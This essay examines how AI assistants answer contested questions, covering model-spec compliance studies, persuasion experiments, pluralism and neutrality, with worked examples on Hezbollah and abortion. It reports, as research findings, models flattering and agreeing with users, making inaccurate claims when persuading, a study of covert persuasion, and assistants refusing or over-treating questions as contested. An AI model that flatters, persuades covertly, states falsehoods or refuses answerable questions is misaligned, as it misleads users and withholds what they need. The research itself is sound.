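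In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. A small model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and the two models had similar political leanings. The method was promising, but employees still decided how to turn the votes into training instructions.

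### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI says in its March post that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because models can learn the wrong lesson in training and training can't cover every situation. It also released a set of compliance tests, on which newer models did better than older ones. OpenAI notes that this slightly exaggerates the improvement, because it tested the older models against rules it had written after training them.

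Outside researchers have found larger gaps. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six companies against more than 100 statements in the companies' published rules. They used each company's own models as judges, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy a judge from the same developer. Compliance still differed by up to 20% between companies. The true gaps could be wider, since a judge may share the faults of the model it grades.

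For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues looked for situations where the rules gave no clear answer. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as fairness and business success. Twelve leading models disagreed significantly on more than 70,000 of them. On the requests where the models disagreed most, OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the company's Model Spec. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but they also described problems with Anthropic's Claude models.

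The researchers traced many of the disagreements to rules that conflicted or were too vague. Their three AI judges often disagreed about whether an answer complied because they interpreted the same rule differently. One judge might rate a refusal with an explanation as compliant, while another might rate it as a violation because it interpreted the rules as requiring the model to help. Low compliance scores can therefore reflect unclear rules as well as models' failure to follow clear ones. More training would help models follow clear rules, but the company would have to rewrite the unclear ones.

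## Experiments on how AI assistants change opinions and language

Claude could make public opinion more uniform, as Anthropic fears, only if conversations with an assistant change people's minds, mostly in the same direction.

### Whether assistants differ in kind from encyclopedias

A web search used to give people a list of pages to compare. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that assistants are replacing this with something closer to an oracle, which gathers and summarizes the evidence and gives a single answer. The answer includes an explanation, so users may feel that they understand the subject, but they often can't see where the claims came from.

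*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) compares assistants with encyclopedias. An encyclopedia gets its authority from editors and contributors, whom readers can identify and challenge. A language model produces statements that are probable given its training text, so no author has judged whether a particular sentence is right. The answer can read like a consensus even when the sources disagreed, and users can't tell which views were common in the training text. Qadri and colleagues think citations only partly solve this, because the model still blends and rewords its sources.

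Assistants can also write a different text for each user and reply to objections, whereas a reader who doubted Joyce's article on race in the eleventh *Britannica* could not ask it for better evidence.

But encyclopedias hid many of their choices too. Qadri and colleagues write that concealing how a claim came about used to take "active effort", such as censorship or destroying records. That fits Le Breton's secret cuts to the *Encyclopédie*, but *Britannica*'s editors concealed the age of hundreds of articles simply by leaving them unchanged. AI models depend on people's choices too, since companies select the training text and write the behavior rules. Qadri and colleagues concede that such choices, including not publishing training data, may be part of why models are hard to inspect.

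The lack of an editor is therefore mostly a difference of degree between AI assistants and printed reference works. Conversation is more likely to be a difference in kind, because no printed work could respond to its readers, and researchers can measure how much it adds to an assistant's influence.

### Models told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, discussed it for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a control group, they moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's position.

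Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The model's ability to reply may not explain all of the difference, because people in the conversations also spent longer on the subject and probably read more arguments.

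The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Asking a model to use facts and evidence worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. Giving it personal details about the participant added less than one point, so tailoring answers mattered less than many people had feared.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, since another model did not become more persuasive when told to invent information. A model that tries to produce 25 relevant facts in one conversation may run out of true ones. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points,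 and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments during real election campaigns. Their models promoted one of the leading candidates, and Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports how far they moved people who supported the other side:

| Election | Participants | Shift among opponents, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
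| United States, 2024 | about 2,300 | 3.9 points toward Harris, 1.5 toward Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points |

Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They also note that a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice is less than one percentage point. In all three countries, the models promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

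Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. This may have made some of them wary, but they had also agreed to pay attention to a political argument, which most voters avoid.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an economic question. It persuaded people in both parties, but less effectively when the researchers had first warned them that it was politically biased. An assistant that people consider neutral may therefore have more influence than one they distrust, whether or not it is neutral.

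### Models with no orders to persuade

These experiments show what a company or campaign could do with a model, but they are a poor guide to ordinary answers. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday use. People in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. In some conversations the model had instructions to hold one of these positions, and in others it had no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model. The 616 participants gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 10.

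| Position assigned to the model | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 toward "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 toward "too far" |
| None | 0.37 toward "not far enough" |

The model with no assigned position changed people's opinions roughly as much as the one defending the view that feminism had gone too far. This suggests that a company can influence opinion without intending to. The result doesn't prove that GPT-4o was biased, because widely accepted arguments for one side may be easier to find, and some participants may have given the answer they thought more respectable. The study also covered only one subject and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

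Frantzi and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always flattered participants or avoided challenging them, but that this was not associated with changes of opinion. Flattery may still matter in the long run. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which chatbots endorsed users' beliefs almost 50% more often than other people did, and users preferred the chatbots that did so. An assistant that mostly agrees with everyone would reinforce people's differences of opinion rather than reduce them.

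The only direct evidence here on uniformity also points that way. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Americans talked to language models about questions from an earlier deliberative poll, in which a cross-section of the public had discussed politics in groups. Afterward, 44% said the conversation had changed their views, but participants' opinions became slightly more spread out. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas in the original poll it had fallen by 0.13. One conversation is a short test, and years of use could still make opinion more uniform, but the result counts against assuming that it will.

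### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a company secretly told its assistant to promote a policy. They built a chatbot service, which 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some voters used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, while the others used an ordinary version. At the end, some voters from the ordinary group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

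| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect was a one-point change in support, small enough that it could easily have been chance. One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service.

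The rarity of the hidden arguments explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that even people who received them moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A sentence or two in an answer about household budgets is a weak argument. Participants who used the altered chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that hid arguments this way could lose customers.

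A slanted answer has more effect when the user is already discussing the subject. In an earlier part of the same study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a balanced account and others a more positive one. Those who got the positive account ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favorable to social media than the others, and more than half of that difference remained three weeks later.

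That test is the closest of these to asking an assistant a contested question. Someone who asks whether euthanasia should be legal has raised the subject and will probably read the whole answer. An answer that leans one way may change that person's opinion more than a passing mention would, though probably less than a deliberate attempt to persuade.

People don't ask such questions very often. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, and only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. The share rises near elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), which used a broader definition, reports that about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day in November. Most people wanted information, but people were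 much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters usually know little about these contests and have few other sources, so a slanted answer could matter more there than in a race for president.

### Writing and speech

Dictionaries standardized English slowly, through schools and printers, whereas AI writing tools can affect a sentence while someone is still typing it. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English, about a favorite food, a celebrity, a festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered some of them suggestions for finishing their sentences.

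With suggestions, the average similarity between the Indians' and Americans' pieces rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where higher numbers mean closer texts. The suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to Americans' unaided writing than they brought Americans' writing to Indians' unaided writing.

The model's first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions often described worship and religious customs. Those who had suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe a holiday almost anywhere. Even the emails, which had little to do with Indian culture, became harder to tell apart. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% of the time with them.

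But GPT-4o had written about half the text in the Indians' pieces and 42% of it in the Americans', so the pieces would have converged even if nobody's own style had changed. Agarwal and colleagues did not test how participants wrote afterward without help. They do cite research by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which the opinions of people who wrote with an opinionated model moved toward its views.

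Speech is better evidence of a change in people's own habits. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues studied recordings of academic talks and podcasts, and found that words ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with ChatGPT's help, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues. Saying "delve" more often is harmless. A change in how people use contested words such as "racism" or "woman" would matter much more, but researchers have yet to show that assistants are causing one.

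Gutoreva and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, which found that generative AI made individual writers more creative but made their stories more similar to one another. The same could happen with answers to contested questions. If a thousand students wrote about democracy with an assistant's help, each might write a better essay, but they might all make the same few arguments.

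### What happens after the experiment

Nobody has measured how assistants affect opinions over several years of ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but they did not follow people for longer. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week and saw no sign that hidden persuasion built up, but eight weeks is short compared with the years a family might have owned an encyclopedia.

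Records of real conversations cover longer periods. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that these records are more realistic than experiments but can't establish what caused a change in someone's behavior, and that AI companies own most of them. A good comparison group is also hard to find. People who never use an assistant differ in many ways from those who do, and they still read articles and talk to friends that assistants have influenced.

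### An illustration of scale

Without such measurements, any estimate of the total effect is guesswork, but simple arithmetic shows which numbers matter most. The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast.

Suppose that a billion people use AI assistants, and that 2% of them ask at some point in a year whether euthanasia should be legal. That makes 20 million people. Suppose also that the answers lean slightly toward legalization and raise support among those 20 million by one percentage point. The assistants will then have created 200,000 additional supporters:

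1,000,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 200,000

The 2% is a guess, but it has some basis. On the service that Velez and colleagues built, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion. At that rate, an average user who had ten conversations a week would discuss abortion about once every five years. At most a fifth of users would therefore raise it in a given year, and probably far fewer, since some would raise it repeatedly. The one-point shift is also small compared with the effects of open persuasion. If only 40% of the shift lasted, as in the one-month follow-up, the total would fall to 80,000.

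The total also depends on whether assistants lean the same way. The table shows how the 20 million people are divided among the assistants, and each assistant that leans moves its own users by one point.

| Assistants | Added support | Lost support | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lean toward legalization | 200,000 | 0 | +200,000 |
| 60% of users have one that leans toward it, 25% one that leans against it, 15% a neutral one | 120,000 | 50,000 | +70,000 |
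| Half have one that leans toward it, half one that leans against it | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Even the largest of these changes amounts to one user in 5,000, too few for any opinion poll to detect. It could still decide a close referendum if many of those people lived in the same country, and the effects of a similar lean on dozens of related questions would add up.

Competition between assistants with different leanings reduces the net change, but people's opinions still change. In the last row of the table, support has shifted by 100,000 people in each direction, and what people think depends more on which assistant they use. If people chose assistants that shared their politics, the two sides could also move further apart. In the 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans of both parties saw nearly all the models as leaning left, so the leading assistants may not offset one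 another well.

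## Proposals for answering contested questions, worked through on two examples

If the leading assistants lean the same way, competition between them won't balance their answers, so how each one handles a contested question matters more. Many of the approaches researchers have proposed build on *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which objected that companies usually train models toward the average of people's preferences and so treat disagreement as noise.

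### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues described three ways a model could reflect disagreement instead. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

A model with Overton pluralism describes all three positions in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. A model with steerable pluralism answers from whatever outlook the user specifies, such as one that gives priority to people with limited mobility. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as residents do, so half the people who ask hear the case for broad expansion and a fifth hear the case for no change.

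Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating an opinion poll but poor for answering individuals, because each person gets one side at random. Sorensen and colleagues also doubted that anyone could say which population a product like ChatGPT should match. Even a model that matches the overall population perfectly can misrepresent the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right.

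Overton pluralism suits a single conversation better, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if people can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". By the last test, a false belief could count as reasonable just because it is popular. Sanger's objection to Wikipedia's rules has the same problem. The researchers saw the risk of false balance and suggested stating how much support each answer has.

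Ordinary training already moves models some way toward Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that trained models give longer answers that combine information an untrained model would spread over several replies. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans to measure how far this goes. Each participant wrote short opinions on three of 60 questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented those opinions, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted an answer as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

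The average model covered about 39% of the viewpoints, and all eight models' answers together covered only 69%. These figures make the answers look narrower than they were, because a rare viewpoint counted as much as a common one. On gun control, for example, participants held six viewpoints, and an answer covering two of them could score 33% while representing about two-thirds of the participants. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who held it raises the average model's coverage to 48%.

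The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) showed that even small models can learn to answer with several perspectives. But *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that rarer perspectives were still underrepresented in models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Companies could also put too much weight on coverage. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can seem more pluralistic by adding views that nobody holds, so testers should also check what share of an answer's views have real supporters. Full coverage may not be a sensible goal for a short answer. Under the grading rules in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), two mainstream viewpoints are enough.

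### Whether an assistant can be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no method, including showing several views, can make AI fully neutral. Any idea of neutrality favors certain values, such as tolerance. The midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Models also learn from biased text and biased human ratings.

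These arguments show that no answer is neutral among all possible values. They don't show that an assistant can't be fair to the two sides of a particular dispute. A referee is not neutral about the rules of soccer but can be neutral between the teams. Fisher and colleagues would probably accept this, since they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. They offer eight ways to approximate it:

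| Approach | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It mentions something related instead | The user may be confused, or take the remark as a hint |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | Long answers and false balance |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
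| Uniform neutrality | It treats similar topics and all users alike | Answers don't fit the person |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's outlook | It may reinforce users' biases |
| System transparency | The company publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | People choose among assistants with different leanings | Contradictory answers, and users need to know the leanings |

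A company can't fully adopt both uniform and reflective neutrality, because uniform neutrality requires answers that don't depend on who is asking, while reflective neutrality requires tailoring them to the user. An assistant that avoids a question can still seem to take a side. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement of 30%.

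Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by how people react. For them, the neutral answer is the one that wins the most approval it can from both sides while keeping their approval equal. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers from five models on 20 political issues. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. These are the average approval scores, from 0 to 1:

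| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People approved of a balanced answer only slightly less than one that agreed with them, which is encouraging for any company that fears losing partisan customers. But people can approve of an inaccurate answer. Stray and colleagues chose only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Their method therefore works only after someone has separated questions of value from questions of fact.

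Neutrality and coverage can also conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results with the 2025 ratings of slant by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and found that models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted. The comparison is weak evidence because it used only seven models and 15 questions, but they suggest a plausible explanation, which is that a bland answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

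In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind ask more broadly when people should trust an AI system that supplies knowledge. They say the system must be competent, make claims that are open to disproof, and behave as an honest and humble expert would. Competence includes explaining why a debate exists and recognizing when experts firmly agree despite loud dissent. To make its claims open to disproof, the system should show its evidence and say what would change its conclusion. These are aims rather than a tested method, but a system that met them would explain why people disagree, which a bare list of views does not.

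### Is Hezbollah a terrorist organization?

Hezbollah is a Lebanese political party with its own armed force and Iran's backing. Governments disagree about how much of it to call terrorist. The United States designated the whole organization in 1997 and again, under a separate power, in 2001. On August 20, 2026, it renewed the second designation and described Hezbollah as an Iranian proxy (Watkins, 2026, *US re-designates Hezbollah as terrorist group and unveils new sanctions*). Britain extended its ban to the political wing in 2019, according to the research project Mapping Militants.

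The European Union has included only Hezbollah's military wing on its terrorist list since 2013. The list of July 30, 2026, reproduced by the Polish legal database Inforlex (2026), still names only that wing, but names Hamas as a whole. According to the Council of the EU's *Sanctions against terrorism* (2026), the EU reviews its list at least every six months, so an assistant should give the date of the version it used.

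These differences have as much to do with policy as with facts. Naharnet, a Lebanese news site, reported that when the EU listed the military wing, it declared that the listing would not prevent dialogue with any political party in Lebanon. The Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group, calls the division between the wings "artificial" in *Now is the time for the global community to rally*. Israel's military, which is fighting Hezbollah, argues similarly in *What Makes Hezbollah a Terror Organization?*, citing public statements by Hezbollah officials that the organization does not separate the two.

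An assistant could simply rule on the question:

> Yes. Hezbollah is a terrorist organization.

This is clear and agrees with American and British law. But a reader would not learn that the EU takes a different position, or that the answer depends on whether attacks by one part of an organization make the whole organization terrorist. A flat "no" would be worse, because it would also leave out that all these governments consider at least the armed wing terrorist.

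A second approach copies a dictionary's numbered senses and attributes the legal one:

> Whether Hezbollah is legally a terrorist organization depends on the country. The United States and Britain list all of Hezbollah, while the European Union lists only its military wing. In everyday use, the term means a group that deliberately attacks civilians for political ends.

Everything in this answer is easy to check, and a reader can see why two well-informed people might disagree. But it gives the everyday meaning without applying it. The attribution is evasive because the reader still doesn't know what Hezbollah has done. The best reply to this objection is to attribute the label but not the acts. If the evidence shows that Hezbollah's members bombed civilians, the assistant should say so in its own voice. If the evidence comes mainly from one government, the assistant should name that government.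 For example, the American intelligence office's page *Lebanese Hizballah* (2026) holds a unit called the Islamic Jihad Organization primarily responsible for the group's terrorist operations overseas.

Due weight would produce something like this:

> Most Western governments consider at least Hezbollah's military wing terrorist, and several apply the label to the whole organization. Iran and some other governments reject the label.

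The reader learns how common each position is among certain governments, but someone had to choose which governments to count. An answer written for readers in Beirut might reasonably start with Lebanese parties. Official lists are also not independent of one another. Cheaito (2026), in *The United States proscription of Hezbollah*, notes that Washington has pressed other states to adopt similar designations, so ten lists are weaker evidence than ten separate investigations.

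Adopting the user's framework works very well for some people. Suppose the user works at a bank in Paris and asks about EU rules:

> Under the EU list of July 30, 2026, only Hezbollah's military wing is designated.

That is what the person asked for, though a bank that handles dollars also needs to know about the American sanctions. Suppose another user writes that Hezbollah is a heroic resistance movement and asks whether it is a terrorist organization. An assistant that adopted this framework would say no, and the user would take that as independent confirmation.

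There is some evidence that models do this. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with opinions from about 1,200 Reddit discussions and found that the answers covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. Reddit's users are not typical of the public, but that doesn't explain why the same model would narrow its answer. A model can therefore cover many views across all its conversations while each user mostly hears agreement, as *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out.

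One proposal is that an assistant should admit the limits of any view it expresses, point out conflicts with other reasonable views, and change its position only for a good reason. For example, it should reconsider if a user produces a new document about Hezbollah's command structure, but not if the user repeats the same claim more angrily. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to follow the user and did poorly at revising their positions for good reasons. An assistant can still adapt safely to users if it lets them choose the standard but not the facts, and names that standard in its answer, for example by writing "under the EU list".

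The last option is to decline:

> I don't take positions on political questions like this one.

Users can at least see a refusal, but it may withhold a fact they need, such as whether Hezbollah is on the British list of terrorist organizations. Someone who sends Hezbollah money could go to prison. A refusal can also imply an answer. If the assistant readily calls al-Qaida a terrorist organization but declines to discuss Hezbollah, it suggests that the two differ.

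That comparison raises the harder objection that deciding a question is contested is already a judgment. A supporter of the American position could complain that an assistant favors Hezbollah by treating its status as open. Models do make such judgments, and not always evenly. *POW* (2025), an audit of which political positions models will argue for, found that most were unwilling or unable to present authoritarian views of the left or right, but would present fairly extreme left-liberal ones.

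No company can avoid drawing a line somewhere. It can publish its test, apply the same test to every group, and divide the question so that only the disputed part counts as contested. Whether Hezbollah's armed wing is on these lists is settled. Whether its members of parliament belong to a terrorist organization is not. An answer along these lines would take something from most of the approaches:

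> As of July 2026, the United States and Britain list all of Hezbollah as a terrorist organization, and the EU lists only its military wing. US intelligence holds one of Hezbollah's units responsible for terrorist operations abroad. Hezbollah is also a political party in Lebanon. Critics of the EU's position argue that the military and political wings are one organization, while the EU has wanted to keep talking to every Lebanese party. If you need this for a legal or financial decision, which country are you in?

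This answer is longer than a "yes", and a reader in a hurry may stop after the first sentence. That sentence includes both positions so that it is fair by itself.

### Is abortion wrong?

Official lists can't help with this question, but parts of it are factual. An assistant can state the law where the user lives. It can say that where medical care is good, women are less likely to die from a legal abortion than from childbirth. It can also say that most medical bodies that have reviewed the evidence think a fetus can't feel pain before about 24 weeks, though some researchers disagree.

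Someone who objects to abortion because it might cause pain has reason to care about the 24 weeks, but someone who believes that every human being has a right to life from conception does not. The remaining disagreement is moral. People disagree about whether a fetus has the same moral standing as a person who has been born, and about whether a woman must continue a pregnancy even if it does.

| Approach | Sample answer |
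|---|---|
| Rule | "No. A fetus is not yet a person, and a woman may decide what happens to her body." |
| List views with attribution | "The Catholic Church teaches that abortion is gravely wrong. Many secular philosophers think it is usually permissible." |
| Apply due weight | "Most Americans think abortion should be legal in most cases, but a large minority do not." |
| Adopt the user's framework | To a Catholic: "Yes. The church teaches that human life deserves protection from conception." |
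| Decline | "That's a personal question, and I don't give opinions on it." |

Declining makes more sense here than it did with Hezbollah, because the assistant would be withholding an opinion rather than a fact. But the person asking may be pregnant and have only a few weeks to decide. The medical facts, the law and the main arguments could help her even if the assistant's opinion would not.

The answer based on due weight is accurate but doesn't address the user's question. It cites a poll about the law, and many people think abortion is wrong but should be legal. A poll about morality wouldn't settle the question either, because a majority can be mistaken. Poll numbers belong in the answer only if the user wants to know what other people think.

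An assistant that only attributes views tells the user who believes what, but not why. Knowing that a church and some philosophers disagree doesn't much help someone who is trying to decide. The assistant should also give each side's reasons, in words its supporters would accept. This guards against evasion too, since explaining an argument properly requires showing where someone could reject it.

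A Catholic who asks what the church teaches should get the church's answer. But a Catholic who asks whether abortion is wrong may be having doubts, and many Catholics disagree with the church's teaching on it. Sorensen and colleagues warned that steering a model by broad group labels risks stereotyping people. The assistant could present the teaching as the church's and ask whether that is what the person wanted.

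The assistant should also correct factual errors whatever the user's outlook. If someone writes that abortion is wrong because it causes breast cancer, the assistant can help with the moral argument but should say that large studies have found no such link. Marchal and colleagues discuss a similar conflict, in which a user wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. A detailed, uncritical account would satisfy the user's curiosity but might make the theory seem respectable. They suggest that assistants supply the missing context by default and otherwise leave the user in control. Some users will find such corrections pedantic, but leaving them misinformed about cancer would do more harm.

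The ruling is the only answer in the table that responds directly to the question, and the user can at least argue with it. But it rests on an assumption about the standing of the fetus, which is the point people dispute, and everyone who asks receives that assumption. The opposite ruling would have the same fault.

Some critics would call refusing to rule cowardly, because moral questions can have right answers, and they are correct about some questions. Slavery is wrong, and an assistant that gave a balanced account of it would mislead people, as OpenAI's rules recognize. Fisher and colleagues likewise thought that models should answer directly on universal rights. In their test of 48 statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights, GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 69% of the time. Both models are now old, but the test shows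 that a company can train a model to treat too much as contested.

It is hard to say why abortion is not like slavery. Many opponents of abortion think it is, because they believe the law denies some human beings their rights in both cases. Supporters of abortion rights can reply that forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy denies her rights. Both sides appeal to universal rights, so an exception for such rights doesn't settle the matter. The best available distinction is that almost everyone who has heard the arguments about slavery now agrees, while people who know the arguments about abortion well remain divided.

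An uncomfortable consequence of that distinction is that an assistant following the same rule in 1780 would have presented the defense of slavery as one of several reasonable views, because many educated people held it. But an assistant that gave rulings would probably have done worse. Most of its makers and most of the writers it learned from would have accepted slavery, and it would probably have stated their view as fact, as *Britannica* did with Joyce's opinions on race in 1911. A balanced answer would at least have shown the abolitionists' case to people who had never read it.

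For abortion, then, a good default answer would set out the moral disagreement and offer the facts:

> People disagree mainly about what moral standing a fetus has, and whether a woman must continue a pregnancy if that standing is high. Those who think abortion is wrong argue that a fetus is a human being with the same right to life as anyone else. Those who think it is not wrong argue that a fetus, at least early on, lacks the awareness that gives people such a right, or that nobody should have to remain pregnant against her will. Many people hold views in between, for example that abortion becomes harder to justify as pregnancy goes on. I can say more about any of these arguments, the medical facts, or the law where you live.

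Not everyone will like a balanced answer. In the study by Stray and colleagues, whether abortion should be legal was one of the hardest questions. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. The researchers attribute such large drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." Changing the wording won't win over someone who feels that way about abortion, but the assistant can still argue that person's side on request, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules allow.
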